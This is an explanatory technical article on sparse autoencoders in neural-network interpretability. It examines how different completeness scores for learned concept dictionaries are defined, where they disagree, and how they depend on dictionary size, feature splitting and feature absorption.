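# How completeness scores for neural network concepts depend on dictionary size, feature splitting and feature absorption

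## Sparse dictionaries and the idea of a complete concept set

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and how those computations lead to its output. Since 2023, much of the field has relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the internal activity of the first as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers label the entries ("Arabic script", "words beginning with S") and treat the list as an inventory of the concepts the studied network uses. The method is still current. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Google's Gemma Scope 2, which supplies such dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family of language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

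A completeness score measures the share of a network's activity, computation or known concepts that a sparse dictionary accounts for. These scores depend on how many entries the researcher chose before training, because of how a dictionary is defined and trained.

### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Each activation in this model is a list of 512 numbers or, equivalently, a point in 512-dimensional space.

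Most neurons don't stand for a single concept. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The linear representation hypothesis identifies concepts with directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the neurons (more of this one, less of that one), and a concept is present to the degree that the activation extends along its pattern. Early evidence came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) recalls the standard example: "man" minus "woman" comes out close to "king" minus "queen", as if one direction carried the difference in both pairs. The version behind SAEs treats an activation as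 a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j v_j \mathbf{w}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $v_j$ is the strength of that feature in the given text. A feature is a property that the studied network itself represents, such as "is written in French". "Sparse" means that nearly all the $v_j$ are zero on any one token. This decomposition is a hypothesis, and some representations don't fit it neatly. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss evidence that the representations of days of the week and months lie on circles, though they add that several overlapping one-dimensional features could produce the same circles.

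A 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Superposition works when features rarely coincide. For example, a layer with two neurons, where every activation is a point on a plane, can represent the concepts "Korean", "code" and "recipe" as three arrows of length 1 from the origin, 120° apart. The reading for each concept is how far the point lies along its arrow. If the text is Korean at strength 2 and nothing else, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The negative readings are interference from the overlap between concepts, and replacing them with zero makes the recovery exact. But if all three concepts are present equally, the arrows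 cancel and the point lands on the origin, where it would also be if none of them were present. Shi and colleagues point out, for this same arrangement, that no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

The expected overlap between randomly drawn directions shrinks as the number of dimensions $D$ grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D}$, according to *SynthSAEBench* (2026). At 512 dimensions it is roughly 0.04, compared with 0.5 on the sheet of paper. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that a space can hold exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers can therefore infer very little from a layer's size about how many features to expect in it.

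Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two neurons and two features whose directions are at right angles. If both directions are rotated 45° from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles to each other.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

If activations are sparse sums of directions, the task is to recover those directions and their strengths from the activations alone. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, but decent approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one, about as powerful as one of the network's own layers, because they worried that a stronger method might find features those layers can't read.

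Start with an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $M$ numbers, where $M$ is the dictionary size:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with $M$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $M$ offsets. Each row yields one score. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes the negative scores and leaves the rest unchanged. The result in position $i$ is $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and latent $i$ "fires" when $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > 0$.

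The decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction in the original space, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. A latent is one dictionary entry, made up of an encoder row that determines when it fires and the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The row and the direction can differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates why with "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A readout at right angles to "happy" can pick out "cat" without interference from "happy", and vice versa.

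Training adjusts the weights over a very large sample of activations (8 billion in the 2023 work) to make a loss small. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as follows, with an extra term in some variants to revive latents that have stopped firing:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda S$$

The left-hand term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty that grows with the activity of the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

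The three arrows make a working SAE with $n = 2$ and $M = 3$. They serve as both encoder rows and decoder directions, all offsets are zero, and $S$ counts the active latents. For Korean at strength 2, the encoder scores are 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns the original point. The squared error is zero and one latent is active, so the loss is $\lambda$. For a text with Korean and code both at strength 1, the scores are ½, ½ and −1, ReLU leaves ½, ½ and 0, and the decoder returns a point halfway between the centre and the original. The squared error is ¼, compared with a squared length of 1 for the activation itself, and two latents are active, so the loss is ¼ + 2$\lambda$. Neither term depends on whether a latent corresponds to a concept. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and the hope is that latents corresponding to concepts achieve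 this best.

The sparsity level, written L0, is the average number of active latents per input. This count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activation strengths (the L1 norm), which reduces the strengths as well as the count and so makes the reconstruction worse. Making every direction ten times longer and every strength ten times smaller would also cut this penalty tenfold without changing the reconstruction. Fixing the length of each $\mathbf{d}_i$ at 1 prevents this. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest scores for each input. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the count itself, using an approximate gradient.

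The researcher chooses the dictionary size $M$, the layer, the training text and the activation function, and controls sparsity either directly through $k$ or indirectly through $\lambda$. Training finds the encoder weights, the directions, the offsets and any thresholds. $M$ can vary widely even for a single layer. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512-neuron layer. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of seven sizes, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. A larger dictionary does not necessarily use more latents per token. The eight dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on the language model GPT-2 Small range from 768 to 98,304 latents, while L0 stays between 35 and 44.

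### Latents, features and labels

Early SAE papers used "feature" both for the entries of the dictionary and for whatever the network represents. Lieberum and colleagues switched to "latent" for the entries to distinguish the two.

If we mix up latents and features when we measure completeness, we assume that they match, which is what we need to test. Suppose a researcher calls all 16,384 entries of a dictionary "features" and then asks what share of the network's features the dictionary contains. Using 16,384 as the numerator assumes that each entry matches something real in the network and that no two entries match the same thing. If the researcher trains a dictionary twice as wide, the number of "features" doubles, though the network hasn't changed.

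In practice, the number of latents in a dictionary doesn't match the number of concepts it captures. Of the 4,096 latents in the main 2023 dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and a further 292 fired less than once in a million. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million latents fire in a 34-million-latent dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, and its makers warn that many likely overlap.

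Training gives each latent an index but no name. To name a latent, a researcher collects pieces of text on which it fires and describes what they have in common. Language models now do much of this work. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write a description from examples, then use only that description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text. They scored how well the predictions matched the actual activations. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one looks only at the strongest examples.

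The Arabic-script latent in "Towards Monosemanticity" shows how far a good label can be trusted. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The latent also fails to activate on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent activates instead.

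Three standard measures capture these two kinds of mistake, treating the latent as a classifier for the concept in its label:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct firings}}{\text{all true cases}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The 81% figure for the Arabic latent is its precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. A latent with a precision of 0.9 that detects 60% of the true cases has an F1 score of 0.72.

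Labelling latents from examples exposes poor precision much better than poor recall, because the examples include only texts on which the latent fired, not those on which it should have fired but didn't. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a latent in one Gemma Scope dictionary that appears to detect tokens beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but doesn't fire on the word "short". This is a case of feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. A researcher going by the labels alone would count "begins with S" as covered.

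A clear label also doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights, and the SAE still had many latents that fired on one particular token, such as "span" or "nature". They could make little sense of its other latents, however, which suggests that the richer labels from the original model reflect something it learned.

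### The hope for a canonical set

All this depends on the idea that there is one correct list of features to find. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical and require it to be unique, complete and atomic. A list is unique if it allows no variations, so two researchers who each find a canonical list have found the same one. It is complete if it includes every feature, and atomic if no item breaks down into simpler ones. For example, an atomic list that has "blue" and "square" would not also include "blue square".

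All three conditions matter for a completeness score. If the list of concepts isn't unique, a dictionary's coverage depends on whose list the researcher checks it against. If the concepts don't have to be atomic, anyone can lengthen the list by adding combinations of them.

Researchers first hoped that neurons, along with attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens), would be these units. Polysemanticity undermined that hope, and researchers turned to SAEs, for which there was decent evidence. Bricken and colleagues had one annotator score neurons and latents without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also trained a second copy of their language model from a different random starting point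 and trained a separate dictionary on it. The typical latent in one dictionary had a counterpart in the other with an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The correlation for the Arabic latent was 0.91.

Based on results like these, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features", which they called the "true features", that an SAE would return if its dictionary had no size limit. They suggested that the true features form tight clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary covers roughly the same ground with fewer, broader latents. As the dictionary grows, one broad latent is replaced by several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. If this were all that happened, dictionary size would only set the level of detail, and the "correct" number of latents would hardly matter. Bricken and colleagues took no position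 on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. Leask and colleagues defined a canonical set in order to argue that SAEs don't find one.

Chanin and colleagues also raise a practical concern about uses where a latent has to track a behaviour fully, such as bias or deception. The absence of an active "deception" latent is informative only if the dictionary has such a latent and it fires every time it should.

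### The missing denominator

A completeness score is a fraction. One option for the denominator is a quantity researchers can measure, either the network's total activity or a layer's total effect on the network's predictions. Bricken and colleagues calculated that their dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and that a dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. They advised taking the numbers with "a significant grain of salt", mainly because they expected a long tail of features, each explaining less than the one before.

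Suppose a network has 1,000 features with a long tail, where the 50 most common account for 90% of its activity. A dictionary that captures those 50 perfectly and nothing else scores 90% if the researcher divides by total activity and 5% if the researcher divides by the number of features. Both scores are correct. Measures of activity also differ in the total they divide by, and Shi and colleagues caution against comparing published "unexplained" shares that use different denominators.

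Dividing by the number of features is closer to what most people mean by a complete set of concepts. Bricken and colleagues asked what fraction of the true features they had discovered, assuming a discrete set of them exists, but couldn't answer. A researcher can list the concepts by hand for a narrow slice of what a network represents, as Chanin and colleagues did with the 26 letters that a word can start with. But nobody has the list of all a network's concepts that we would need to calculate the fraction for the whole network.

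## What completeness scores count and what they divide by

Researchers don't have a full list of a model's concepts, so they calculate completeness from things they can measure. They compare the rebuilt activation with the original, check how well the model still predicts text, trace influence through the network, or test the dictionary against a shorter list of concepts. These methods can give very different percentages for the same dictionary, and widening the dictionary can improve one score without changing another.

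### Variance explained

Variance explained compares the rebuilt activations with the originals:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. The numerator is the average squared reconstruction error, and the denominator is the variance of the activations. A dictionary that returned the average activation for every token would score 0.

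Dividing the squared error by the average squared length of the activations, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$, instead of by their variance gives a different score. Suppose the average activation has a squared length of 9, the variance around it is 1, and the squared error is 0.2. The dictionary explains 80% of the variance but 98% of the squared length. The squared length includes the 9 from the average activation, which the decoder's constant offset can supply without any latent firing.

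Under either version, a concept counts in proportion to how common it is and to the square of its strength. If a feature appears on a share $p$ of tokens at strength $v$, at right angles to everything else in the activation, a dictionary without a latent for it has an extra squared error of about $pv^2$. For a feature on one token in 100,000, with $v^2$ equal to a tenth of the total variance, this lowers the score by 0.0001 percentage points. A dictionary could lack a thousand such features and score only 0.1 percentage points lower.

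### Loss recovered

Variance explained gives no extra weight to the parts of the activation that later layers use. To measure those, researchers run the language model with the SAE's output in place of the original activation and see how much its predictions suffer. They measure this with the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the score as:

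$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the original model, $H_*$ is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $H_0$ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. The denominator measures how much zero ablation increases the loss, and the numerator measures how much of that increase the SAE avoids.

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the SAE is 3.4. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 6.6 of a possible 7, or 94%. Another common baseline is mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over many tokens. This tends to raise the loss less, since the average is closer to what later layers normally receive. If mean ablation gives a loss of 7, the same SAE recovers 3.6 of a possible 4, or 90%.

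The SAE did exactly as much damage in both cases. We can see this by rewriting the score as one minus the added loss divided by the baseline's added loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H_* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

A harsher baseline affects the score only by enlarging the denominator. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8, so a model with a baseline loss of 10 has lost nearly everything it learned. Most SAEs will score well against that baseline. An added loss of 0.4 means that the model's typical probability for the right token has fallen by about a third, which few people would guess from "94% recovered". The choice of baseline can't change the ranking of dictionaries trained on the same layer, but it can distort comparisons between layers or between models.

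Missing a rare concept also has little effect on the average loss. If a missing latent raises the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005, even if the concept determined the model's answer on that token.

### Replacement and completeness in attribution graphs

Loss recovered does not show the steps by which the model reached its prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the computation runs through latents. Their dictionaries are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of a layer's MLP (its block of neurons) from the input to that layer. A latent in a per-layer transcoder contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer, while one in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

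One test is to replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction and run the model, so that errors build up from layer to layer. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model, which had 10 million latents, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. To avoid trivial cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 latents.

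To study a single prompt, researchers use a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's error back in at each layer as a fixed quantity. This makes its output identical to the original model's, so researchers measure how much that output depends on the errors. An attribution graph maps this local model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens (called embedding nodes), the latents that fired, the errors, and the candidate next tokens. Each edge is the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and researchers can't interpret them.

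Ameisen and colleagues make all edge weights positive and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and one node's influence on another is the sum over all paths between them. With the scaled weights in a matrix $A$, the matrix of influences is:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Only embedding nodes, which represent the prompt, and error nodes have no inputs, so all influence on the output starts at one or the other. The replacement score is the share that starts at embedding nodes, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain in a joint review by researchers from five organizations.

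The completeness score is more lenient. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the average share of a node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

Suppose a token activates latent A, which activates latent B, which produces the output. If latent A, latent B and the output each get 10% of their input from an error node, completeness is 90%, while replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With seven steps instead of three, completeness would still be 90%, but replacement would fall to 48%.

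Path length therefore affects comparisons between dictionaries. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. In graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. When the prompt contains "Copenhagen", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer graph collapses into latents in the first layer. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read and should help its replacement score. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may really work through some of those steps, in which case the shorter path misrepresents it.

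Ameisen and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million latents on the 18-layer model and evaluated graphs on 260 prompts. They report "large but diminishing returns" on both scores from adding latents, though switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more. They trained the larger dictionaries for more steps, so part of the gain from adding latents may come from longer training.

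Larger dictionaries were worse in some ways that neither score measures. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original model, the downstream effects matched slightly less well for larger dictionaries. Individual latents also became less general. In a set of twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", no latent fired on every prompt.

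A more serious gap is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed at the values they had on the prompt, so they include what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, in a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally". It omits the interesting fact that the model attends to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. This omission creates no error node, so it doesn't lower either score.

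Published scores also depend on how much of the graph the researchers keep. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they usually prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. An average over prompts can also hide failures on individual prompts. In the graph for a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

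### Coverage of a known list

None of the scores so far requires anyone to specify which concepts the dictionary should contain, but board games make this possible. Karvonen and colleagues used one language model trained on transcripts of chess games and another trained on Othello. The transcripts contain only moves, not board positions, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, can recover the positions of the pieces from both models' activations.

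The reference list for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, such as "white knight on f3". The list for Othello has 128. To calculate coverage, Karvonen and colleagues find the latent that best detects each entry and average the F1 scores of these best latents:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

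$\mathcal{G}$ is the list, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is a yes-or-no detector that is on when latent $i$'s activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

A simpler test counts a concept as covered if its best latent's score passes a cutoff. The result can depend heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the best latents for four concepts have F1 scores of 0.95, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.30, which average 0.71. Coverage is 25% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 75% with a cutoff of 0.75.

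Board reconstruction, the other score that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, lets several latents share the work. On 1,000 games, they found all the latents that detect each entry with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that an entry was true whenever any of its latents fired, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board, leaving out empty squares. Their best results were:

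| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes show that nearly all the board information is present in the activations, so the low coverage is due to the dictionaries. We would expect the gap between coverage and reconstruction if several latents divide up each entry. Suppose five latents each detect "white knight on f3" in a different fifth of the positions where it is true, with no false positives. Each latent then has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and an F1 score of 0.33. The entry adds only 0.33 to the sum for coverage, although the five latents together reconstruct it perfectly.

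A coverage score also needs a floor for comparison. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to $p$, the share of positions where the entry is true, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.33 for an entry that is true 20% of the time and 0.04 for one that is true 2% of the time. The random-weight model reaches 0.27 in Othello and only 0.11 in chess, perhaps because Othello squares fill up with only two kinds of disc, while any given chess piece is rarely on any given square. Board reconstruction can also have a high floor. Shi and colleagues note that if pieces still on their starting squares count, it reaches 0.52 at the first layer of the model, where probes find little board information.

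These scores also depend on which concepts are on the list and how they are worded. Shi and colleagues point out that a list can include concepts the model encodes poorly and omit others it does encode. For example, Karvonen and colleagues found a latent that fires when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the pieces are. It doesn't count towards coverage of the 768 piece placements, though they also made a separate list of strategic concepts. Wording matters because the models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black, so a latent for "my knight on f3" would look wrong half the time on a list that uses colours. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only activations from just before White's moves, when "my" and "white" mean the same thing.

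Reference lists for ordinary language are limited to narrow topics, as in Anthropic's search for gaps in its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

### Predicting the output from concepts alone

Researchers used the term "completeness" for image and text classifiers before anyone applied SAEs to language models. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a set of concepts as complete if the concepts' scores are enough to recover the classifier's predictions. Researchers still study the idea, most recently in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026).

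To calculate the score, Yeh and colleagues first measure how far an activation extends along each concept's direction and set weak readings to zero. They then train a small network $g$ to turn these concept scores back into an activation, and feed the result into the remaining layers of the classifier. The completeness score compares the accuracy of this route with the classifier's normal accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both:

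$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{chance}}$$

Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that together have a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. If chance accuracy is 50%, the four concepts alone give an accuracy of about 89%. Two of the concepts are mostly negative (one contains direct criticism, the other words like "not" and "doesn't") and two are mostly positive.

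Film reviews contain more than four concepts, but the denominator here is the classifier's success at a single two-way decision, so anything the network represents that doesn't help with this decision is irrelevant to the score. When Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a classifier for 50 kinds of animals, they found 53 concepts. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and a set of concepts that is complete for one of its tasks may be nearly useless for another.

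Yeh and colleagues note that the score can also be high for concepts that make no sense to people. The network $g$ has 500 hidden units in their experiments, so it can use complicated combinations of the concept scores that a person reading the list of concepts would not think of.

Unlike variance explained, this score doesn't have to rise as the list grows. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the exclusive-or of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts, so changing any one of them flips the output. With $m-1$ of the concepts, one can only guess the output, and the completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. Crediting that concept with the whole score would be unfair, so Yeh and colleagues divide the score using Shapley values, which average each concept's contribution over all possible orders of adding them. In this example, each concept gets $1/m$.

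### Latents with acceptable labels

Another way to judge a dictionary is to have people or language models label its latents and then test the labels. The score is the number of latents whose labels pass, divided by the number of latents in the dictionary.

Even this denominator depends on which latents are counted. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents included 168 that never fired and 292 that almost never did. If 3,000 latents had acceptable labels, they would make up 73% of all the latents, 76% of those that ever fired, and 83% of those that fired more than very rarely.

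The main weakness of this score is that it compares the dictionary only with itself. A dictionary of ten well-labelled latents would score 100%, however many concepts it left out. An acceptable label can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied latents that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, where they could check each latent against every possible pair of two-digit numbers. Judging from text examples alone, they had thought that one latent detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse in areas like refusals, where this kind of check doesn't exist.

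A score can count only labelled latents and still use a denominator from outside the dictionary. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) modifies the two attribution-graph scores to count only influence from latents its method has grouped by concept. These versions therefore depend on how much influence the ungrouped latents have rather than how many there are.

### Why the scores disagree

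| Score | What it counts | What it divides by | Needs a concept list? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Variance that the dictionary rebuilds | Total variance of the activations | No | Rare or weak concepts |
| Loss recovered | Damage to predictions that the SAE avoids | Damage from ablating the activation | No | Concepts that rarely affect predictions |
| Replacement | Influence that starts at the prompt's tokens | Influence from tokens and errors | No | Attention, and steps that the dictionary skips |
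| Graph completeness | Inputs from tokens and latents | All inputs, weighted by influence | No | Attention, and errors that build up along a path |
| Coverage | F1 score of the best latent for each concept | Number of concepts on the list | Yes | Concepts missing from the list |
| Board reconstruction | Agreement between predicted and real boards | Number of test boards | Yes | Whether one latent or many detect a concept |
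| Concept-score completeness | Accuracy above chance from concepts alone | The model's accuracy above chance | No, only the concepts under test | Everything irrelevant to the task |
| Label coverage | Latents with acceptable labels | Latents in the dictionary | No | Concepts without a latent |

Explained variance and concept-score completeness can differ greatly, as a version of the exclusive-or example shows. Suppose there are ten concepts, each present half the time, all equally strong and at right angles to one another. A dictionary with perfect latents for nine of them explains 90% of the variance, but its concept-score completeness is 0 because the exclusive-or depends on all ten. The film reviews probably show the reverse, since four directions can determine a two-way decision while leaving most of the activation unexplained.

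Training to improve one score can also worsen another. Lindsey and colleagues further trained transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model's predictions with transcoders would match those of the original. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the two sets of predictions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained share of variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning that slightly more of the influence in the model's graphs came from errors.

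Adding skip connections, which let a transcoder pass part of its input straight to its output without using any latents, led to a similar conflict. Skip connections reduced the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but for GPT-2 they didn't improve the replacement score. Everything the skip connection carries, including errors from earlier layers, improves reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier latents counts toward the replacement score.

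Karvonen and colleagues found that whether a larger dictionary looked better depended on the score. They trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents on the board-game models, and the two sizes did equally well on loss recovered and sparsity. The larger dictionaries had better coverage and board reconstruction, but measuring those gains required a list of board positions to check against.

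## New concepts that appear in larger dictionaries

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can represent concepts that a smaller one misses, or they can represent the same concepts in finer pieces and new combinations. Only the first kind adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. We can't distinguish the two kinds by their labels alone. A latent labelled "make sure" may be new, or it may repeat information that several broader latents in the smaller dictionary together represent. Leask and colleagues therefore tested latents by moving them from one dictionary to another.

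### SAE stitching

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its active latents, so a researcher can add the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller SAE trained on the same layer. Leask and colleagues call this SAE stitching. If the squared error falls, the latent supplies something the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already supplied most of what the latent adds, so the output now includes it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

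A simple case shows where the border lies. Suppose an activation contains a feature at strength $f$ along the direction $\mathbf{d}$, and the smaller SAE has just one related latent, with direction $\mathbf{u}$. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The best the smaller SAE can do is to add $cf\mathbf{u}$, which leaves a squared error of $f^2(1-c^2)$. Adding the larger SAE's latent supplies $f\mathbf{d}$ in full, so the output is now too large by $cf\mathbf{u}$:

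$$\underbrace{f^2(1-c^2)}_{\text{error before}} \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{f^2c^2}_{\text{error after}}$$

The error falls if $c^2$ is less than ½, or $c$ is below about 0.71. At $c = 0.3$ the error drops from $0.91f^2$ to $0.09f^2$, and at $c = 0.99$ it rises from $0.02f^2$ to $0.98f^2$.

Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity as a shortcut. They count latent $i$ of the larger SAE as novel if its closest match among the smaller SAE's latents falls below a threshold $\theta$:

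$$\max_j \; \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{large}},\, \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{small}}\right) < \theta$$

For GPT-2 Small, they set $\theta$ to 0.7 after looking at how the error changed as they added latents one at a time. This value is almost exactly the border in the simple case.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in their larger dictionary (43%) have no close match in the 768-latent one. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cuts its squared error by almost 10%. The full difference in error between the two dictionaries is 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement from doubling the dictionary size.

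Leask and colleagues link a small-SAE latent to a large-SAE latent wherever their similarity exceeds the threshold, then swap each linked group of small-SAE latents for its counterparts in the larger SAE. Swapping a single group usually raises the error a little and nearly always reduces the number of active latents. Once the novel latents have been added, however, the swaps lower the error on average. By alternating between adding novel latents and swapping groups, they move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

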